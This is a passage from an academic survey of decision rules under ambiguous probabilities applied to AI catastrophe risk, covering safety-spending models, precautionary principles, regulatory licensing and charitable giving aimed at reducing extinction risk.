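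Critics of imprecise probabilities can use this result to argue that ranges are never the most accurate beliefs to hold. The philosopher James Joyce responds by giving up the idea that one number can measure the accuracy of an imprecise belief. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler would keep the single number and drop strictness. Honest forecasters would then never expect to score worse than they would by misreporting, but they may expect to score equally well. Seidenfeld and his colleagues offered a strictly proper rule that uses more than one number, where later numbers count only when the earlier ones tie. It works for forecasters who follow maxmin, or who apply maxmin to the E-admissible options.

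In 2025 Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet proposed choosing at random among several methods for turning a forecaster's range into a single probability, such as taking the upper edge or the midpoint, and telling forecasters which method the decision-maker will use. The random choice gives forecasters a reason to report the whole range honestly, but they have to adopt the decision-maker's method as their own while they are being scored.

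Even a perfect scoring rule would take a long time to separate good forecasts of catastrophe from bad ones. If one forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.001 per release and another puts it at 0.05, it takes about 60 releases without a catastrophe before the record favours the first by 20 to 1. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters therefore have to be scored on other questions, such as whether a model will pass a test or whether a safeguard will fail within a year. Good results on those questions are some evidence of judgement, but forecasters who predict ordinary failures well may still be wrong about catastrophes.

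## Regulation and safety spending when the risk is a range

Governments have to set AI budgets and rules long before anyone can tell whose forecasts of catastrophe are good. Economists can use a single probability of catastrophe to calculate how much is worth spending, because governments already put a price on small risks of death. A range of probabilities gives a range of sums, so officials need a decision rule to choose among them.

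### A safety budget from a single probability

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life. US agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

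Jones's model has a dangerous period of T years, usually ten, at the end of which AI may cause extinction. A typical person spends a share x of income on safety each year and consumes the rest, c. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where V is the value of the rest of their life, β discounts it because it lies in the future, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Tx)]

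Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of that share. The best level of spending, x, is where the consumption given up for one more unit of spending is worth as much as the risk that unit removes, or u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

In Jones's baseline, the risk δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, and was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. All of these figures were calculated without placing any value on future generations.

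The model's spending percentages are too high given the value it places on a life. The baseline plan costs 15.8% of income in each of ten years, or 1.58 years' income per person, and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, so this reduction is worth only about 0.6 years' income. The plan looks worthwhile because the model includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With a ten-year period, correcting this changes the optimal spending in the same way as dividing the risk by ten. Optimal spending is then zero if the risk is below about 2.4%, but rises to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5% and 15.8% if it is 10%.

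The correction weakens the claim that a 1% risk justifies a large budget, but a government that accepted the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% would still have reason to spend far more than 1% of GDP.

The economist Danial Lashkari raises other doubts in a set of slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* Covid-19 killed identifiable people and the costs of fighting it were clear, but it is much less clear what a government would buy with an AI safety budget. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so safety spending can't be chosen separately from development. Lashkari also questions whether human extinction should be valued as just the death of every individual, as it is in the model.

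### Putting a range on the risk

Lashkari suggests using maxmin to account for ambiguity. To illustrate how the budget changes, suppose the risk lies between 0.1% and 5%, with a best guess of 0.5%, as in the release example. The table gives annual spending as a share of GDP, with the other parameters at Jones's baseline.

| Rule | Jones's formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the best guess | 8.3% | 0 |
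| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 25.7% | 0.8% |
| Minimax regret | 20.1% | 2.2% |
| Maxmin | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| E-admissibility | 0 to 32.6% | 0 to 8.3% |

A maxmin government budgets as if the risk were 5%, the top of the range, because a higher risk worsens the expected outcome at every level of spending. Under E-admissibility, it could justify any budget from zero to the maxmin figure. Under the corrected formula, research that raised the bottom of the range above 2.4% would rule out spending nothing, even if the top stayed the same.

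### Doubt about whether the spending works

Uncertainty about effectiveness can instead lower the budget. In Jones's results, optimal spending is 7.2% of GDP when the effectiveness parameter ξ is 0.2, 15.8% when it is 0.5 and 12.5% when it is 0.8. It is highest at intermediate effectiveness because spending that hardly works isn't worth much, while very effective spending soon removes most of the removable risk. Jones's baseline happens to be close to the value of ξ that gives the largest budget.

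A maxmin government assumes both the highest risk and the lowest effectiveness of safety spending. Suppose the removable share φ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, while the risk still ranges from 0.1% to 5%. Under the corrected formula, the government now spends nothing. It budgets as if the risk were 5% and only a fifth of it removable, and at those values the benefit of the first dollar spent is less than its cost. If the evidence doesn't rule out that spending is useless, a maxmin government spends nothing, however large the risk might be.

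With the same two ranges, minimax regret gives a very different answer of 4.9% of GDP, because it also counts the government's loss from not funding safety measures that would have worked. So a general appeal to caution does not determine how much to spend. Anyone who argues for safety spending on grounds of ambiguity has to explain why ambiguity about the risk should count for more than ambiguity about the remedy.

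A government could also start with a modest programme and learn from it whether the spending helps. Jones's model leaves this out because it has only one decision. Lashkari recommends a version in which decisions and information develop together over time.

### Developing AI or leaving it alone

Jones assumes that AI will be developed. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth. They divide the path to catastrophe into four steps: the arrival of AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work (p₁), its takeover of major decisions (p₂), misalignment of its goals with human flourishing (p₃), and, if its goals start out well aligned, an inability to correct them later (p₄). This gives

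p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities to 0.5 to express ignorance gives 19%. The same values gave only 6.25% for the four survival stories, because all four protections had to fail. Here, either misalignment or incorrigibility is enough once AI has taken over. If each probability is instead between 0.3 and 0.7, the result ranges from about 4.6% to 45%.

How much of this risk is tolerable depends mostly on the shape of the utility function. Growiec and Prettner consider utility functions that grow without limit as consumption rises and others that approach a ceiling. They prefer the second type because it fits most estimates of individual risk aversion. Suppose people now consume ten times what they need to survive. With the highest level of risk aversion they consider, present utility is 0.9 and the ceiling is 1, so a gamble between unlimited wealth and extinction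 is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 10%. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, a hundredfold increase in consumption would justify a chance of extinction of up to 67%.

In the logarithmic case, replacing the range with a single number would not change the decision, because 67% is above the whole range. With the ceiling, a maxmin planner would refuse the gamble, and so would a planner who used 19%. Only a planner who believed the risk was near the bottom of the range would accept.

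Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety and alignment. Unlike Jones, they allow for extinction long after an AI takeover. They acknowledge that nobody has asked experts for the four separate probabilities, and that applying individuals' risk attitudes to humanity's survival is largely untested.

### Are the probabilities fit for policy at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers that such models start from. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted theory, or showing a good record of personal judgement. Astronomers can combine the first two for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but forecasters have no comparable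 data or theory for extinction by AI.

They argue that a good forecasting record doesn't help either, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

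Those totals depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events should see about three of them happen. If the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none happens, so seeing none is some evidence of overestimation. Overestimates of rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Their other point still holds, because accuracy about other kinds of rare events may not carry over to AI.

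They also defend their recommendation on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should refuse to restrict AI development and should adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

In effect, this is a rule of unanimity with a default. A government departs from the present policy only if the new one does better under every probability in the set. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule for individuals in the 1980s. In the release example, the default decides the outcome. If developers are free to release by default, a regulator may not impose restrictions, because release is better when c is 0.001. If the default is hold, a developer may not release, because hold is better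 when c is 0.05. The second version resembles a strict precautionary principle, under which developers have to prove that a system is safe.

A reader commenting below the essay suggests that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The first point amounts to maximality without a default, since it rules out neither action nor inaction. The second calls for an act that does well at both ends of the range. None of the three acts in the release example is best at both ends, so a regulator would need a further rule such as minimax regret, which selects "restrict". People who demand a halt because the risk might be high are using a rule closer to maxmin.

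Narayanan and Kapoor can defend their default on grounds of liberty, which requires no knowledge of the risk. That defence is disputable, because releasing a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. They also predict that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. If that were true for every probability in the set, restrictions would be the worse choice under every decision rule, but the prediction needs the same kind of evidence that they say the other side lacks.

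Taken literally, "even if the risk is negligible" is also a very demanding test. Suppose a safeguard lowers utility by 0.2 units but reduces the loss in a catastrophe by 100. Its expected net benefit is 0.3 at the best guess of c = 0.005 and 4.8 at c = 0.05, but −0.1 at c = 0.001, so a government following the rule would reject it. If the risk is allowed to be zero, any safeguard that has drawbacks and only limits catastrophes will fail. The measures that pass have other benefits, such as better security against ordinary attacks.

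### A precautionary principle for ambiguous evidence

The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on environment and development, says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (Henry and Henry, 2002) turns this idea into a claim about which options a planner may ignore.

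One version of the precautionary principle represents scientific knowledge as a set of probability distributions. An event is unambiguous if all the distributions give it the same probability, and an act is unambiguous if its outcome depends only on such events. A "non-precautionary" planner maximises expected utility but considers only unambiguous acts, and otherwise continues with business as usual. The principle holds that planning this way is suboptimal.

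The main example is a country that burns coal and could switch to gas, pay for research into clean energy, or do both. Suppose carbon emissions have a known 0.5 chance of harming the climate. The harm would cost 100 with coal and 40 with gas, and switching costs 30. The expected gain from switching is 0.5 × 60 − 30 = 0, so the non-precautionary planner is indifferent between coal and gas. Research costs 3 and helps only if emissions are harmful and the research succeeds. Scientists can say only that the probability of both is at least 0.1, so the non-precautionary planner never considers research. Yet even a planner who uses the Choquet integral with lower probabilities gives research alone a score of 100 × 0.1 − 3 = 7, and research combined with gas a score of 1.

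Precaution doesn't always mean holding back, since here it favours a new project with uncertain results. But the principle is weak. Henry and Henry call their theorem trivial, because removing options can never help a planner and may remove the best one. They also say ambiguity aversion is irrelevant to it. An optimist and a pessimist could both accept the principle and then choose opposite acts. The 2008 model of Basili and colleagues, by contrast, builds pessimism about unfamiliar losses into the principle.

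In the release example, release and restrict are both ambiguous acts because their outcomes depend on whether there is a catastrophe. A non-precautionary planner who starts from hold would consider neither. One who starts from release would not consider restrict or hold, because the gain from switching would also be ambiguous. Henry and Henry's principle requires both planners to compare all three acts but provides no method for doing so.

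### Many small deployments

More familiar versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity when a very serious harm is likely enough. Replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Kate Vredenburgh argues that such a principle may never stop dangerous AI, because each new system adds only a little risk. The argument draws on Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022). Suppose the principle applies to any activity with at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and developers release a hundred systems, each with an independent 0.05% chance of causing one. The principle permits every release, but together the releases carry a 4.9% chance of catastrophe.

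Vredenburgh adds that the threshold is usually vague, so even a regulator who knows it is close has no clear reason to stop at any particular system. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge a single release or the whole series. If a regulator judges each release separately, the benefits will usually seem to outweigh the tiny risk. The choice of scope depends on culture and politics, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose a short horizon.

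Some ambiguity models have the same problem. Suppose a hundred deployments each bring one hundredth of the benefits and harms in the release example, and all depend on the same unknown c. Holding scores 0.

| Rule | One deployment | All hundred together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, c = 0.005 | 0.03 | 2.95 |
| Maxmin | −0.43 | −42.5 |
| Smooth ambiguity | 0.03 | −18.2 |
| Extra weight on unfamiliar losses | 0.03 | −41.6 |

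Under smooth ambiguity, each deployment passes when judged alone, because aversion to ambiguity hardly affects choices with small stakes. A model that gives extra weight to unfamiliar losses also approves each one, because a single deployment can lose at most 10, which is within the familiar range, even though all of them together can lose 1000. A chooser using smooth ambiguity can avoid this error by evaluating each new deployment together with those already made. The developer would then stop after the twelfth.

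Under maxmin, a package never scores below the sum of its parts, so if each deployment beats holding, all of them together do too. But someone using maxmin can still reject each part of a package that beats holding as a whole, as with release and the emergency measure.

The permissive rules can lead to a sure loss even with two acts. Suppose one deployment gains 10 if some unknown fact is true and loses 12 if it is false, while a second loses 12 if the fact is true and gains 10 if it is false. E-admissibility permits either one, but together they lose 2 in both cases. Alpha-maxmin with α = 0.4 also accepts both, since each scores 1.2 when judged alone. A regulator who uses any of these rules should keep a running total of gains and losses across all deployments, which is hard when several competing companies make them.

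### Licences that only safe providers want

Regulators also must deal with developers who know more about their systems than they reveal. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) use credal sets to work out when a regulator can get unsafe developers to stay away voluntarily. These sets contain forbidden patterns of behaviour rather than the regulator's estimates of a risk.

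The regulator sees only evidence of how the system behaves, such as its errors on test questions, and can't inspect its code or training. The provider knows the probability distribution of this evidence, but neither side knows how a particular test will turn out. The regulator decides which distributions are compliant, charges an entry fee C, and offers a menu of licences. Each licence states how much the provider may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap R. The provider picks the licence with the highest expected earnings and enters the market only if they exceed C.

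The scheme works perfectly if no non-compliant provider can expect to recover the fee and every compliant provider can find a licence that more than covers it. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu of licences that achieves this exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, which they define as convex and closed (meaning that it includes its boundary).

Convexity is necessary because a licence's expected earnings are an average over test results. If two non-compliant systems would both fail to recover the fee, so would any random mixture of them. If the rule counts that mixture as compliant, then any menu that attracts it also attracts at least one of the originals. Conversely, if the set of non-compliant systems is closed and convex, then for each compliant system, some way of scoring test results gives it a higher average than every non-compliant system. The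 regulator can turn this score into a licence by rescaling it so that the best non-compliant system expects to earn exactly C.

Many natural rules fail the condition. Suppose a rule requires at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One system is 95% accurate for the first group and 70% for the second, and another has the reverse accuracies. Both systems break the rule, but a provider who assigns each user to one of the two with equal probability achieves 82.5% for both groups. A list of separate requirements usually has the same weakness.

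Singh and colleagues regard the mixture as a way to evade the rule without improving the systems. But it meets the rule as written, so a regulator who objects to it must care about something else. Singh and colleagues suggest either forbidding all such mixtures, which would also exclude some compliant providers, or replacing the rule with one based on a weighted average of the groups' accuracies. With equal weights and the same 80% threshold, both original systems would pass.

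Their three experiments test different parts of the scheme:

- A simulated provider mixed three forbidden distributions equally. A regulator who tested against each of the three separately granted it a profitable licence. One who tested against all their mixtures did not.
- In an image task, one system had learned to recognise water birds partly by the water behind them, and another had been trained to rely less on the background. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second system's licence grew to the cap, while the first never recovered its fee.
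- A fairness rule limited the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to less than 0.6. No unfair provider could expect to profit, but providers with a difference of 0.5 also stayed out, and participation began only at 0.45.

The image result is less impressive than it looks, because the regulator defined the forbidden set by mixing the offending system itself with random guesses, and a real regulator would not have that system in advance. In the fairness experiment, compliant providers stayed out because the test used a substitute for the true difference. The substitute averages 0.18 plus 0.8 times the true difference, so it reaches the limit of 0.6 when the true difference is only 0.525. Just below that point, the licence grows too slowly to be worth the fee.

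A limit on the probability of catastrophe would meet the theorem's condition, since any mixture of systems that are too dangerous is also too dangerous. But the incentive would be tiny. Suppose each deployment must have less than a 0.001 chance of catastrophe, and the licence pays nothing after a catastrophe. The licence can then pay at most 1/0.999 times the fee after one safe deployment if it is to keep violators out, so even a perfectly safe provider would gain only about 0.1% of the fee. The permitted earnings would reach 2.7 times the fee only after about 1,000 safe deployments.

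The provider would also have to know its own probability of catastrophe. A provider that follows maxmin and thinks this probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.002 would stay out, even if the true value were 0.0001, while a more optimistic provider with a dangerous system might enter. Singh and colleagues assume that providers know their own distributions and maximise expected earnings, but acknowledge that real providers may be risk-averse, make mistakes or coordinate. The scheme therefore suits failures that testers can observe often, such as unfair decisions or unreliable answers, much better than catastrophes whose probability even the provider doesn't know.

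## Whether ambiguity aversion favours work against extinction

Like the government, but on a smaller scale, a private donor must choose between work that might make human extinction less likely and a project with well-measured benefits, such as handing out malaria nets. Both the chance of extinction and the effect of the work are ambiguous, but several philosophers deny that a donor who dislikes ambiguity should therefore pay for the nets. A donor can dislike ambiguity about how the world will go, or ambiguity about how much their own gift changes it, and the two attitudes can lead to opposite choices.

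### The state of the world and the difference made

Suppose a catastrophe costs 1000 units of utility and, as in the release example, has a probability c between 0.001 and 0.05. Safety work would remove between 1% and 10% of that risk. The alternative adds 0.1 units for certain and leaves the risk unchanged.

If the donor applies maxmin to the outcome for the world, the worst case for both options is c = 0.05. The expected outcome without a donation is then −50. The alternative raises it to −49.9, while safety work at its least effective raises it to −49.5, so the donor funds the safety work.

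If the donor instead applies maxmin to the difference the donation makes, the worst case for safety work is c = 0.001, because there is hardly any risk to remove. The work then adds 1000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01, a tenth of what the alternative adds, so the donor funds the alternative. Applying maxmin to the outcome itself focuses the donor on high values of c, where the outcome is worst and safety work does the most good.

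Expected utility maximisers rank the options the same under both of these ways of measuring, because subtracting what would have happened without the donation takes the same amount from every option. Minimax regret and maximality also give the same verdicts either way, because they compare options with each other under each distribution. Maximality permits both options, while minimax regret favours the safety work, whose largest regret is 0.09, compared with 4.9 for the alternative.

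Safety work might also do harm, for example if research meant to make AI safer also made it more powerful. Suppose the work raises the risk by 1% of its present level at worst, and still lowers it by 10% at best.

| Worst effect of the work | Maxmin applied to | Safety work | Alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 1% of the risk | Outcome | −49.5 | −49.9 | Safety work |
| Removes 1% of the risk | Difference made | 0.01 | 0.1 | Alternative |
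| Adds 1% to the risk | Outcome | −50.5 | −49.9 | Alternative |
| Adds 1% to the risk | Difference made | −0.5 | 0.1 | Alternative |

Now both kinds of donor choose the alternative, and the work doesn't have to be harmful for them to do so. A donor who looks at outcomes funds the work only if it is sure to remove more than 0.2% of the risk. A donor who looks at the difference they make funds it only if it is sure to remove more than 10%.

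With less pessimism, the usual pattern can reverse. Under alpha-maxmin with 80% of the weight on the worst case, and with possible harm included, the donor who looks at outcomes still prefers the alternative (−40.1 against −40.6), but the donor who looks at the difference made now prefers the safety work (0.6 against 0.1). The difference made is greatest when the risk is high and the work removes a tenth of it, which is worth 5, whereas the outcome is best when the risk is low and the work hardly matters. So aversion to ambiguity about outcomes doesn't always favour work against extinction.

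### Unnecessary work and insufficient work

A simpler model separates two ways safety work can fail to make a difference. It may be unnecessary, because humanity would have survived anyway, or insufficient, because extinction happens despite it. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, and a project with known benefits adds 1 in either case. The donor knows nothing about the probabilities and applies maxmin to outcomes.

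| What the donor knows | Project | Safety work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work would prevent extinction, but may be unnecessary | 1 or 101 | 100 | Safety work |
| Extinction is certain without the work, which may be insufficient | 1 | 0 or 100 | Project |

The safety work removes all the ambiguity in the first case and creates it in the second. But only an almost totally pessimistic donor would choose the project in the second case. Under alpha-maxmin, the work scores 100 × (1 − α) there, which is more than the project's score of 1 whenever α is below 0.99. In the first case, the donor prefers the work at any α above 0.01. A donor with α = 0.9, who is very averse to ambiguity, therefore funds the work in both cases.

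The model breaks down for real donors, who can't rule out either kind of failure. If the work might be unnecessary, insufficient or decisive, the worst case under both options is that extinction happens anyway, and the best is that it was never going to happen. The project then scores exactly 1 higher at every α, because alpha-maxmin uses only the best and worst cases and so gives no weight to the possibility that the work saves everyone. The model also assumes that a single gift can decide humanity's survival, that the work can't do harm and that the project has no effect on the risk.

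### What should an altruist be averse to?

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. They argue that an altruist who dislikes ambiguity should dislike it in the state of the world, rather than in the difference they themselves make, and illustrate this with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You will already receive 100 dollars if the ball drawn from the second urn is red, and you can add a bet that pays 100 dollars on black, from either urn. The bet on the second urn is more ambiguous taken alone, but it guarantees you 100 dollars overall, so an ambiguity-averse person should take it.

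They see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparations, for instance, makes the world's prospects more ambiguous. In the numerical example, the expected outcome without a donation can be anything from −50 to −1, a range of 49. Safety work that is sure to help narrows the range to 48.6, while work that might add 1% to the risk widens it to 49.6. So their argument depends on some assurance that the work won't backfire. They say it would be too pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to do harm. That is reasonable as a best guess, but a maxmin donor can reject the work because of a single distribution in the credal set under which it does harm.

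Greaves and MacAskill also dispute how low the range can go. They estimate that malaria nets save 0.025 lives per 100 dollars. For work on AI risk to save only 0.001, there would have to be just 10¹⁴ future people and a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a billion dollars would have to reduce that chance by only 0.001% in relative terms. They don't think any reasonable credal set contains a distribution that gives such a low figure, though they are more confident that the distribution would be unreasonable as a single best guess. If the lowest figure in the set were above 0.025, even a maxmin donor who cared only about making a difference would fund the AI work.

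Their other reply is that ambiguity aversion is irrational, for which they cite Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticisms. Anyone who accepts this need not consider what ambiguity aversion favours, but the reply gives no guidance to donors who remain ambiguity-averse.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) explain why caring about the difference one makes oneself fits badly with benevolence. They describe Jon, who can help after a landslide. If it is mild, Jon saves two people and one dies. If it is severe, Jon saves six and 14 die. Someone who only wants to make the biggest difference would hope for the severe landslide. That wish doesn't change what Jon does, but such preferences can lead to worse choices under uncertainty, especially when many people share them.

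Suppose each of two donors can either do 0.4 units of good for certain or back one of two rival theories about a disease. Exactly one theory is right, nobody knows how likely each is to be right, and backing the right one does 1 unit of good, while backing the wrong one does none. If each donor applies maxmin to the difference they make themselves, both take the certain 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If they had backed different theories, the total would have been 1 whichever was right.

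*Better difference-making views* objects that this kind of aversion privileges a default option, the one from which the difference is measured, and that it may favour inaction because almost anything could backfire. Doing nothing makes a difference of exactly 0 by definition, so a maxmin donor who looks only at the difference made would keep the money if the nets could conceivably do more harm than good.

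Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. They consider whether people might want this because it gives their lives meaning, but a donor with that motive is partly pursuing something for themselves.

### Dividing donations and insuring the world

If a donor maximises expected utility and their gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does, they have no reason to split it between charities. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) shows that an ambiguity-averse donor sometimes has a reason to. Suppose you have 200 dollars for two charities, A and B, and each 100 dollars does 2 units of good if the charity's method works and 1 if it doesn't. Either A's method has a 0.25 chance of working and B's has a 0.75 chance, or the reverse, perhaps because the methods rest on opposing scientific models.

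Giving everything to either A or B has an expected value of 2.5 or 3.5. Giving 100 dollars to each has an expected value of exactly 3, so a maxmin donor splits the money. Splitting loses this advantage if both chances could be 0.25 at once, because its worst-case expected value is then also 2.5.

Buchak points out that the argument assumes a world with no ambiguity of its own. If most other donors already give to A, someone who cares about the total should give everything to B as a hedge. If A protects against a threat whose probability is already ambiguous, that can be a reason to give everything to A.

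Buchak also compares three programmes in an example where a very bad event has a utility of −100, a very good event has a utility of 100, and utility is otherwise 0. A steady programme adds a little over 1 if neither event happens. "Existential insurance" lowers the probability of the bad event by 0.01, and an "existential lottery" ticket raises the probability of the good event by 0.01. Each adds 1 to expected utility. To examine ambiguity aversion, Buchak lets the two changes in probability range equally far above and below 0.01.

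| Attitude | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | All three equal |
| Averse to risk only | Insurance, steady programme, lottery |
| Averse to ambiguity only | Steady programme, then insurance and lottery equal |

Risk aversion favours insurance because insurance adds utility in the worst outcomes. The popular idea that cautious donors should prefer a sure benefit therefore depends on ambiguity aversion, and even then strong risk aversion can make insurance preferable.

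This apparent result against Greaves and MacAskill comes from treating the existing danger as known and only the programme's effect as ambiguous. When the starting point is fixed, ambiguity about the difference made is the same as ambiguity about the outcome. Suppose instead that the probability of the bad event is between 0.02 and 0.18, and insurance removes a tenth of it. Insurance then adds 0.2 when the danger is smallest and 1.8 when it is greatest, while the steady programme adds 1. A maxmin donor who cares about outcomes buys the insurance, because it adds more in the worst case for the world. One who cares about the difference made chooses the steady programme, because insurance might add only 0.2.

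### Risk aversion and a long, miserable future

Buchak's ranking favours insurance against extinction only if extinction is the worst thing that can happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a future worse than extinction. Pettigrew's argument uses precise probabilities, so it concerns risk rather than ambiguity.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
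|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 0.99 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation can lower or raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three probabilities change in proportion. Lowering the chance of extinction adds about a billion units of expected utility, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

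Pettigrew then applies Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, using p^1.5 as the distorted value of a probability p. The long happy future gets a decision weight of about 3 in 100 million, and the miserable one gets 15 in 100 million. On these weights, a longer future is a bad gamble, so the best donation is one that makes extinction more likely. This degree of risk aversion is moderate, as someone with it would prefer 36 units for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing.

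The conclusion is sensitive to the probability of the miserable future, which nobody can estimate well. At the same level of risk aversion, lowering that probability from 10 in 100 million to below about 4 in 100 million would reverse the conclusion. Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction, and expects many readers to reject either the assumption that goodness is total happiness or the ethics built on it.

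Pettigrew extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. Suppose the leader of eight climbers roped together must decide whether to risk serious injury to everyone to reach the summit. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could harm others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Future people will probably include many who are risk-averse, so everyone should choose cautiously on their behalf.

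Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk doesn't support Pettigrew's method. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both are risk-averse and weight a probability p of the better outcome as p², so each values the toss at 11 × 0.25 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed. Pettigrew's method adds up welfare before applying the aversion to risk, so it recommends the toss even though both people would reject it.

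Respecting those attitudes would mean working out how good the gamble is for each person and then combining the results. This fails when the choice affects who will exist, because someone who doesn't exist in some outcomes has no level of welfare there, so we can't assign the gamble a value for them. Mogensen knows of no principle that works whether or not the choice affects who will exist. The reply undermines the attempt to impose caution on everyone for the sake of future people, but it doesn't affect Pettigrew's original argument for donors who are risk-averse themselves.

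Ambiguity could lead to a similar conclusion without any aversion to risk. If the credal set contained a distribution under which a long miserable future was more likely than a long happy one, maxmin over outcomes could count against prolonging humanity's future.

### Cluelessness

The comparison so far has treated the effects of the nets as known, but saving lives also changes the size of later populations, economic growth and the politics of the countries involved. A donation that adds 0.1 would have no overall benefit if it also raised the probability of the catastrophe, a loss of 1000, by just 0.0001.

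Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Lewis (2023) describes it in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*: an action's consequences spread far into the future, and the unknown ones probably matter more than those we can assess and are unlikely to cancel out exactly. This makes it hard to see how we can judge one action better than another.

Everyday choices are less troubling because there is no more reason to expect good long-run effects than bad ones. Going shopping today instead of tomorrow might alter who is born centuries from now, but the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accept that such effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves argued in 2016 that this reasoning fails when there are real considerations on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, there is some evidence that malaria nets increase later populations and some that they reduce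 them, and people also disagree about whether a larger population would be good.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers a donor who responds to such evidence with a credal set and applies maximality. The donor is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, and Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. Mogensen cites an estimate that the nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. Suppose the nets do 1 unit more foreseeable good, but the difference in long-term effects could be anywhere from −100 to 100. The nets have the higher expected value under some distributions in the credal set and Make-A-Wish does under others, so maximality permits donating to either.

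Mogensen argues that no compelling decision theory takes the long-term future and our uncertainty about it seriously while also supporting the usual rankings of charities. The argument also applies to work against extinction, since its long-term effects are uncertain too. Mogensen doesn't conclude that the two charities are equally good, and would like to see a theory that does support the usual rankings.

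### Should a donor act on a best guess?

Many people respond that a donor has to do something, and might as well act on a best guess. A credence, or degree of belief, can be precise and still fragile, meaning that a little more evidence would change it a lot. On this view, fragility is a reason to look for more evidence before giving, but the donor can still compare the options now.

Supporters of precise credences also note that people who give exact probabilities for political events do better than chance, even on questions that seem too unclear to forecast. They argue that a forecaster who reported only wide ranges would discard information. They add that a donor who finds some members of a credal set less believable than others can weight them accordingly and arrive at a single probability.

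Those who favour imprecise credences reply that a forced answer isn't the same as a belief. Someone made to name the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of extinction might say 0.55, yet think the evidence supports nothing narrower than 0.45 to 0.65. The forced number may also depend on an arbitrary choice of method. In the original example, safety work adds between 0.01 and 5, with a midpoint of about 2.5. Multiplying the midpoint of the risk by the midpoint of the share removed gives about 1.4. Using geometric means instead, because the top of each range is many times the bottom, gives about 0.22.

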